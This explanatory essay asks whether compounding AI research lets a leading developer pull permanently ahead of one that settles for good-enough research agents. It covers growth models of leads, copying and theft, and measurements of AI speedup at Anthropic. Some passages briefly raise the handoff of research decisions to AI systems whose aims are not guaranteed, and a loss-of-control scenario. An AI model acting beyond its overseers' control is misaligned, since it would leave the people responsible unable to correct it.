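# Does compounding AI research punish developers that settle for good-enough research agents?

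## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and they now use their own AI systems for part of the research that produces the next ones. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research yields better AI, a developer's small head start may grow into a permanent lead. Some people conclude that a developer cannot settle for good-enough AI research agents. This conclusion matters for safety as well as business. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists competitive pressure among the forces that lead companies to pass research work, and eventually research decisions, to AI systems whose aims the companies cannot guarantee.

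### AI research and research agents

A current AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, reports that one large training run can take three months or more. Much of the research comes before such a run. Researchers think of a change to the data, the network's design or the training method, write the code, test the change on a small scale and use the results to decide whether to include it in the next large run. Every test uses experiment compute, the computing power a developer devotes to trying out ideas rather than serving customers.

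A good idea usually lets a developer get more out of the same computing power. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such ideas compute multipliers. With a multiplier of two, a developer spends $5 million to get performance that used to cost $10 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. Companies put the savings straight into more capable models, so a developer that is ahead on ideas soon has better models than its rivals.

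In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). A research agent is an AI system that does part of either. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's agents match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but are much worse than them at judging which goals to pursue.

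One of their examples shows how people and agents divided research work in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Pistillo and colleagues note that by August 2026 agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, while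 people still set the broad direction and made the final decisions on large or risky steps.

### What "good enough" means

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way people and organisations choose when they cannot survey every option. A satisficer sets a standard, which Simon called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon considered this reasonable because searching takes time and information, and a decision-maker short of both often does better with a sensible standard than with a hopeless search for the best option. In his account, the standard also rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

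A developer satisfices on research agents when it sets a standard for them and, once they meet it, stops improving them or limits what they may do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering one such limit, a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more of the research, though it has not specified which decisions. A developer might prefer good-enough agents because they cost less, or because its staff can still check their work.

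The developer's exposure depends on the kind of standard it picks. If it picks a fixed standard, such as agents that can do a week's work unaided, it can keep meeting that standard and still drop out of the competition. A developer that aims to stay within six months of the leader is also satisficing, but its standard rises as the leader progresses. The argument applies to this developer only if staying within six months becomes impossible.

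### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Better research agents speed up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better agents, which speed up research again. This is the research feedback loop.
3. A head start therefore grows.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances fast enough to cancel that growth.
5. A developer that settles for good-enough research agents therefore falls behind permanently.

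Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism behind premises 1 and 2 as a growing workforce. Each generation of agents does more research tasks, faster and better, which adds to a developer's effective research staff and helps it build a better generation. They estimate that once agents reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops; better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because agents replace people in a rising share of the steps, so each advance speeds up more of the process than the last.

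Software matters most to this argument because a developer can put an improved agent to work almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), think it plausible that software progress could keep accelerating after full automation, even with a fixed stock of hardware.

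Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why proponents think settling for "good enough" agents puts a developer at such a disadvantage. Under this law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people do 10% of the original work and agents do the rest instantly, research runs ten times as fast as before. Cutting the human share to 5% makes it twenty times as fast. In this example, a developer that leaves 10% of the work to people moves at half the speed of a rival that leaves 5%, which is why Pistillo and colleagues write that the disadvantage of holding back on automation keeps growing.

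However, the example leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments and training runs. If these take up 40% of the original time no matter who is in charge, the same cut in the human share raises the speed only from 2 times to about 2.2 times the original, and the penalty for keeping people involved nearly disappears.

Any of the five premises can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 would fail if agents wrote code ten times faster but research as a whole hardly sped up, because experiments were still the slow part. Premise 2 would fail if agents raised the pace of research once, by a fixed factor, while new ideas grew harder to find, so that research went faster but did not keep accelerating. Premise 3 can fail even if the loop works perfectly, since followers have research agents too, and a rival that follows the same accelerating path six months later remains six months behind. Premise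 4 fails if capabilities diffuse to rivals through publication, imitation, staff moves, product access or theft faster than the leader adds new ones.

Premise 5 adds two claims that premises 1 to 4 do not establish, though it looks like a mere conclusion from them. The first is that the strength of a developer's research agents determines its pace, whatever chips, data and staff it has. The second is that by the time the developer sees the leader pulling away, raising its standard for agents no longer helps.

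Small doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. A reader who thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely to be true if the earlier ones are should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%.

### From Good to Bostrom to the present form

The feedback loop is the oldest part of the argument. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His reasoning supports premises 1 and 2 but not the others, because he was comparing machines with people and did not address rival builders.

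In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to rival projects. He asked whether one project could get so far ahead of all others that it could dominate the world, a position he called a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended on how far followers usually trail the leading project and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If followers trail by months and the transition takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

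The argument about good-enough agents requires only a decisive advantage within AI, a lead so large that rivals can no longer contest it by their own efforts, rather than world domination. But Bostrom's comparison still applies, because a long period of improvement gives a developer that stopped early time to notice and start again.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument much of its present form in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies expert opinion and places this reasoning in the dominance doctrine. According to that doctrine, once AI systems do most or all of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", at an ever faster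 rate, so even a small lead at that point becomes insurmountable. The leader can then turn it into military and economic supremacy.

Amadori and colleagues report this view without adopting it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine they describe expect equally fast progress but think that people will lose control of the resulting systems, so winning the competition would not benefit the winner. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress, with AI taking over much human work while the economic and political order survives. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between the camps.

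The doctrine in this summary is also firmer than most of the statements that Amadori and colleagues cite for it. Only one of those statements, from a document for investors, is an unhedged prediction. Aschenbrenner wrote "plausible", and Amodei wrote "could". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher critical of the rhetoric of an AI race, also wrote "plausible", and he listed the assumptions behind the scenario before granting that AI might at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

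### What developers have written

Anthropic prepared that document in 2023. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarizes it from a report by the news site TechCrunch, which had obtained a copy. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as powerful as the systems of the day. It told investors that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

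This is a strong claim about leads, but it refers to companies in the plural, so it allows for several winners. The sentence before it, as AIwire quotes it, is about automating large portions of the economy, and the quoted passages don't mention agents speeding up research. A reader can infer only one thing about how ambitious research agents should be, which is that second-best models lose. A company asking for money has an incentive to sound certain, and the prediction can't be tested until the cycles it covers begin in 2027.

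Amodei's essay of January 2025 is more careful. He considered a world in which China cannot obtain the millions of chips he thought the most advanced AI would require. He wrote that it was unclear whether American dominance would last in that world, but that there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. This amounts to premises 1 to 3, offered as a possibility. In his scenario the competitors are countries, and American export controls on chips hold China back. He did not discuss how capable a company's research agents ought to be.

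Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026 with *2028*, a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The paper argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield more algorithmic improvements, and that this loop will tighten as models do more of the research. A compute advantage thus compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself". Two other passages are hard to reconcile with a lead that grows by itself. Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a fixed lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects to do so only if governments tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It also objects to the word "race", because there may be no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. This lead is weaker than the one in premises 3 and 4 because governments must keep defending it.

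Among developers' statements, *When AI builds itself* comes closest to addressing the question of settling for good-enough research agents. Favaro and Clark explain that a pause in AI development would be hard to enforce because whoever carries on while others pause "could inherit the lead". They add that a pause by one company alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else. On this account, a developer that holds back may lose first place, but that is much less serious than being unable to catch up again. Favaro and Clark are also discussing a halt to frontier development, which is a far larger step than capping the abilities of research agents.

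Pistillo and colleagues come nearest to stating premise 5 for companies. They argue that companies lose the most by holding back on automation where an early lead could become permanent, and add that the companies themselves expect such a lead. Their evidence is the sentence about a durable lead in Anthropic's policy paper, but that sentence is about the United States and China. Applying it to companies weakens the case, because Anthropic's reasoning starts from a large gap in computing power maintained by export controls, and those controls do not maintain such a gap between American companies. Rivals in the same country can also hire each other's staff. The premises might still hold between companies, but they would need separate evidence.

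None of these statements contains the full argument. Anthropic has written several times, with varying confidence and mostly about countries, that a lead may last. Readers have to supply the step from there to "good-enough research agents are not enough."

### Who doubts which premise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises doubts about premise 1 and about how far it leads to premise 2. It cites a pilot study in which the median estimate of the chance that six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters. Those estimates are from before November 2026, when the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, probably with help from AI research.

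Premise 2 has the most named critics. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that automating research effort is useful but cannot drive enormous progress by itself, because computing power is scarce. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the need for real-world data to limit the speed of progress. Davidson, who takes the feedback loop seriously, told the same publication that limited computing power was the strongest objection to it.

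Against premise 4, Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on a leader's power. Other sceptics point out that a follower with access to the leader's newest model could use it to build the next one, without having paid to develop the earlier generations. The reply is that a leader can prevent this by keeping its best research agents for internal use, although capabilities could still spread through theft or the movement of staff.

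The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the permanence claimed in premise 5 in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, so he doubts that a lead during a two-year window decides the competition between nations.

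## When does a small head start grow, and when does it stay small?

Premise 3 is that a head start grows. Whether it does depends on what one measures. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, while the capability gap is how far apart the two are in ability on the same date. If a leader's research agents do twice as much work per day as a rival's, and both developers double their agents' output every six months, the time lead is six months and the capability gap is a factor of two. Some years later, a doubling might take only a month. If the rival still trails by six months, it is six doublings behind, and the leader's agents do 64 times as much work.

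A head start, measured in time, can also shrink while the capability gap stays fixed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the other's level. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have 16 times as much computing power. These numbers are illustrative, but in general the same gap takes less time to close when everyone can work faster.

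A ratio is usually a more informative measure of a gap than a difference, because ten extra units matter a lot to a developer that has five and very little to one that has a thousand.

### Why the follower repeats the leader's path

Suppose two developers follow the same growth rule, and each one's pace depends only on its own level. The follower then takes as long as the leader did to get from each level to the next, so it retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay.

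If a developer at level x advances at pace f(x), then dx/dt = f(x), and the time it needs to climb from level a to level b is the integral of 1/f(x) from a to b. This time doesn't depend on the calendar date or the rival's position, so the follower's delay stays fixed at the time it needs to climb from its own starting level to the leader's.

If the leader starts at level 1 and the follower at 0.9, the ratio between them starts at 1.11. In this example, the capability gap can vary a lot while the delay hardly changes.

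| Pace per year equals | Time passed | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square root of the level | 10 years | 36 | 35.4 | 1.02 | 0.10 years |
| the level itself | 10 years | 22,026 | 19,824 | 1.11 | 0.11 years |
| the level squared | 0.9 years | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.11 years |
| the level squared | 0.99 years | 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 0.11 years |

The delay is between 37 and 41 days under all three rules.

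Under the square-root rule, the research feedback loop makes both developers progress faster as their level rises. But their pace rises less than in proportion to their level, so their percentage growth slows. The follower ends up within 2% of the leader without copying anything.

When pace equals the level, growth is exponential, as in a savings account. Two savers who earn the same interest rate keep the same ratio of wealth however long their money compounds. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, asked why people expect money to grow steadily but intelligence to explode. Part of the answer may be that an explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise with the level, whereas a larger bank balance does not ordinarily earn a higher interest rate.

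When pace equals the level squared, the growth rate rises. The leader needs half a year to go from 1 to 2, a quarter of a year to go from 2 to 4 and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. Under this equation, its level would become infinite after exactly one year, which is impossible, so some limit must set in earlier. Until then the gap widens quickly, because the leader makes most of its gains in the most recent few weeks, which the follower has not reached yet.

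All three results follow from the fact that, under a shared rule, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the factor by which the leader has grown during the delay. With a constant delay, that factor rises only if the leader's percentage growth rate rises. Compounding alone therefore raises this ratio only when growth is faster than exponential, and whether AI progress is that fast depends on research returns. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times as large. If both follow the same hyperbolic path (the squared rule with a different constant), the larger economy takes a growing share of the total.

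The gap can also close. Suppose progress under the squared rule stops at level 100, perhaps because the easy improvements have run out. When the leader reaches that level, it is 12 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches it 41 days later, and the gap is gone. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to do something in those 41 days that the follower cannot undo, such as securing most of the available chips.

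In measurements of real AI systems, the size of the capability gap depends on the scale used. Research output that grows from 1 to 10 to 100 goes from 0 to 1 to 2 on a scale that counts factors of ten, so the same growth may look explosive on one scale and steady on another. The time lead doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because it is measured only from the dates on which each developer reached a given level.

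### Comparing the lag with the length of the takeoff

Bostrom compared the usual lag between projects with the duration of the takeoff, his term for the climb past human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as Grace's discussion, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes weeks at most.

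To estimate the lag between a leading project and its nearest rival, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The lag was one to four months for satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, so two projects might or might not go through a moderate takeoff at the same time.

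Six races between two governments are weak evidence for predicting lags between AI companies. All six involved hardware that took years to build, and in many of them the laggard had help from spies or published information.

Comparing the lag with the length of the takeoff leaves out the takeoff's shape, even when the figure for the lag is reliable. If the takeoff in the example runs from level 1 to level 100, the leader takes 18 years under the square-root rule, and the follower is at 99 when the leader finishes. Under exponential growth, the leader takes 4.6 years and the follower is at 90. Under the squared rule, the leader takes just under a year, and the follower is only at 8.3, because the leader goes from 10 to 100 in 33 days and the follower is 41 days behind. The takeoff is still about nine times as long as that delay, so a comparison of lengths alone would suggest a much closer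 race.

The importance of a lag therefore depends on how long it is compared with the final, fastest part of the takeoff. Bostrom illustrated this with a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. It finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, although both projects had been in the takeoff together for six months.

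Gan's scenario has similar proportions, and Gan describes more of the mechanism. The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway up Gan's capability scale and about three to cover the rest. By Gan's equations, the leader has covered about 29% of the scale at month 12, so a rival that stayed exactly six months behind would be at 29% when the leader finished. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the strength of the feedback, so the scenario is not evidence that a real takeoff would have this shape.

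Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the improvement in a project's AI comes from the outside world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast, which makes a growing gap less likely. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. If the changes were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

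### A dispute about a graph

All these calculations keep the time lead constant. Participants in an online forum argued about this assumption when one of them praised a graph in which technological progress accelerates sharply while the time between competitors stays the same, so the leader pulls far ahead of the others. The participant thought people paid too little attention to this effect, and called it one of the most elegant ways to argue that a decisive strategic advantage is likely.

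A critic called this speculation, arguing that the graph rested on an arbitrary assumption that time leads stay constant and on another that progress speeds up very rapidly. The critic's counterexample was that AI-assisted attempts to steal a leader's code, model weights (a model's adjustable numbers) and training data improve as AI does, which shrinks the time lead. It is unclear why a follower would stay the same number of months behind when both sides can do far more in a month.

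"Arbitrary" is too strong, because a constant time lead follows from the example's two conditions, that developers share a growth rule and that each one's pace depends only on its own level. But the critic is right that someone has to defend those conditions. Real developers don't all follow the same growth rule, and they affect each other's pace. The graph shows what happens to the capability gap if the time lead holds, but it isn't evidence that the lead will hold.

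### What makes the time lead grow

A time lead can grow when being ahead brings in money. A developer with the best model can win more customers, spend the earnings on chips and run more experiments. When the follower reaches the same level a year later, it earns less than the leader did, because a better product is already on the market. It then has to make the next step with less computing power than the leader had. A developer's pace now depends on its rank as well as its level, so the follower no longer repeats the leader's path. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled a related process between two economies, in which gaps in technology, deployment and hardware reinforce each other. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses its title phrase only for this kind of competition, where feedback makes the lead compound, and not for merely being ahead.

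The follower may also have a weaker growth rule for reasons unrelated to its rank, such as less capable staff or export controls on chips. Suppose that growth is exponential and the follower always moves at 80% of the pace the leader had at the same level, so it needs 15 months to do what the leader did in 12. Over ten years, its delay grows from about seven weeks to 2.6 years, and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's rises from 1.11 to 8.2. The gap therefore widens even under ordinary exponential growth. A developer that freezes its research agents while its rivals keep improving theirs chooses a weaker growth rule.

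*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares simulated paths that start at the same capability but have feedback of different strengths. In these simulations, a brief episode in which progress amplifies itself can create a lasting capability lead, because only one of the paths includes the episode. If two developers both went through the same episode, one shortly after the other, the follower would make up most of the lost ground during its own episode.

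Secrecy lengthens the leader's time lead by cutting off help to the follower, so its effect depends on how much help the follower was getting. In Gan's scenario, diffusion from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. At the same capability and on the same date, the follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Cutting off all diffusion would leave such a rival far behind but would barely slow one that did most of its own research. The 81% follows from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, that the follower trails by about six months and would need about 12 to catch up if the leader stopped.

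### What makes it shrink

Anything that speeds up both developers on the same date shortens the time lead. Better chips are the clearest example. If chips double both developers' research capacity every year, the follower passes each level with more computing power than the leader had at that level. A short time lead then halves each year, even if neither developer learns anything from the other. Published research has the same effect. A developer that is 100 private ideas ahead, in a field that produces 100 ideas a year, has a lead of one year. If the field starts to produce 1,000 ideas a year and everyone can use them, the same 100 ideas give a lead of just over a month.

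Followers can also avoid the leader's mistakes. If half of the leader's experiments were dead ends and the follower knows which ones, it can make the same progress with half the experiments. Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that something is possible. Forethought gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a graph showing that performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer, and that alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. This advantage runs out as the follower gets close to the leader, because fewer known mistakes are left to avoid.

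Rivals can also pool their work. Forethought points out that countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the other 75% if the rest traded among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased, then argued against, a similar view of AI projects, which holds that growth will be continuous and spread among many projects, and that coalitions will form to offset the leader's advantage. Competing companies may not share their best research methods, though, since each would also be helping its other competitors.

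In Gan's model, copying brings the gap between leader and follower to a steady size. Suppose the leader gains v points of capability a month, the follower gains a points from its own research, and copying closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap each month. A wider gap leaves more to copy, so the gap settles at (v − a)/d points, where copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower research. Dividing by the leader's speed gives a time lead of (1 − a/v)/d months.

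If a leader gains 5 points a month, and a follower gains 2 from its own research and closes 10% of the gap each month by copying, the gap settles at 30 points and the time lead at six months. If research agents then double the speed of both developers' own research, the gap doubles to 60 points, but the time lead stays at six months. If the agents double the speed of copying as well, the gap returns to 30 points and the time lead falls to three months. So the forum critic's objection depends on whether AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up research.

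On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at human speed. So if one country were progressing at 100 times the normal rate, ideas would not reach its rivals 100 times faster. This describes gossip and staff changing jobs well. It is less convincing for theft of model weights, because a single successful intrusion can transfer months of progress at once, and AI can do much of the work of stealing them.

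The formula also limits the time lead. A follower that does no research of its own and closes 10% of the gap each month falls ten months behind and no further, however fast the leader moves. This assumes the follower can copy the same share of the gap however wide it becomes, which Bostrom doubted. He compared a follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered by the riders in front but loses that shelter after dropping too far back. A laggard may lack the understanding or equipment to use the leader's discoveries, and a leader far enough ahead may be able to sabotage its rivals or stop leaks. Copying would then limit the lead only while it was small.

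## How much do AI research agents already speed up AI development?

The growth rules in these examples assume premise 1, that better research agents speed up AI research. By late 2026, several groups had tried to measure this effect, and their estimates ranged from almost nothing to a factor of eight. Much of the variation comes from the groups measuring different things: how fast people finish tasks, how much code they write, how much useful research they do, or how quickly a company's models improve.

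### From faster tasks to better models

A large gain in coding speed may produce only a small gain in research output, and the same may be true between research output and model improvement. Suppose AI lets a researcher write code four times as fast, and coding used to take half of her week. She works only 1.6 times as fast overall, because the rest of her work takes as long as before (Amdahl's law). If she uses the saved time to make charts she would never have made by hand, she writes much more code but does little more research. Even if her research output doubles, she and her colleagues still share the same amount of compute for experiments, so the company's models may improve less than twice as fast.

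Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked about the value of their work. For example, it asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

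METR had expected the gap between speed and value. AI makes some low-value tasks much faster to do, so people do more of them. For example, an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data might once have taken days and now takes an hour, but the project may hardly need it.

Even the value figures may be too high, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment from 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took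 part.

Experiments can underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in a later trial withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR considers its result a likely lower bound on the speedup.

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. The factor rose from 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second.

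Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research this might mean. He began with a standard formula from economics, in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding took only 30% of the time, the factor falls to about 1.9.

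The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution, meaning how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa varied this assumption and found that it hardly changed the result.

| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
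| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, researchers move the time they save on coding to other work. They must then have become extremely fast at coding to merge eight times as much code in the little time they still spend on it. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects nearly cancel at a factor of eight.

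The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code that an expensive experiment depends on. Adjusting for this, Kwa lowers the estimated increase in output to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also need more lines for the same function. In the 2025 experiment, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though the margin of error was very wide. If the same holds at Anthropic, the increase in output is about 2 times. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, or written only because people enjoy making it.

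Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5 times, from coding agents alone. The true figure could be higher, because he assumes AI doesn't help with other work. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and it is easy to get a lower number. If AI code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains adds nothing to research, then useful code rose by a factor of 2.7 and the simple formula gives an output gain of only 1.6.

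Research also needs computing power, so a company's research speeds up by less than its researchers do. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up equals the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. This may explain why Anthropic could report an enormous rise in code soon after stating, in April 2026, that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a lasting doubling.

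The same rules give a rough estimate of how much better agents speed up research. If half of research time goes to coding and compute stays the same, the code figures imply that research was 1.3 times as fast as without AI in the last quarter of 2025 and 1.8 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that had kept the older agents would have done research at about 73% of the speed of one that upgraded. The true difference is probably smaller if much of the extra code was padding, but larger if the newer agents also helped with work other than coding.

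### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Productivity figures don't show whether the models themselves improve faster. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's methods. From August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

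METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this figure is very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval reflects only one way of analysing the data. With other analysis choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration.

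When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. Which explanation is right matters because a 40% rise supports premise 1 much less than a doubling does.

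A faster trend can also be confused with a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with one big step from Mythos, its largest class of model, and an unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation untenable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. Training a larger model can produce such a jump without anyone doing research faster, so the steeper trend is the part that bears on premise 1.

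METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been about 1.2. That help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure from Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's rule. The match is only weak evidence that the figure is right, since both numbers are guesses and they use different starting dates.

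METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

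Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and important intermediate measures. METR could still state what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions relied on them. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic withheld the information because it could speed up other developers, so this kind of secrecy can also slow copying.

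Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. It is uncertain whether a faster-rising index reflects faster progress on open-ended work, because the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of them.

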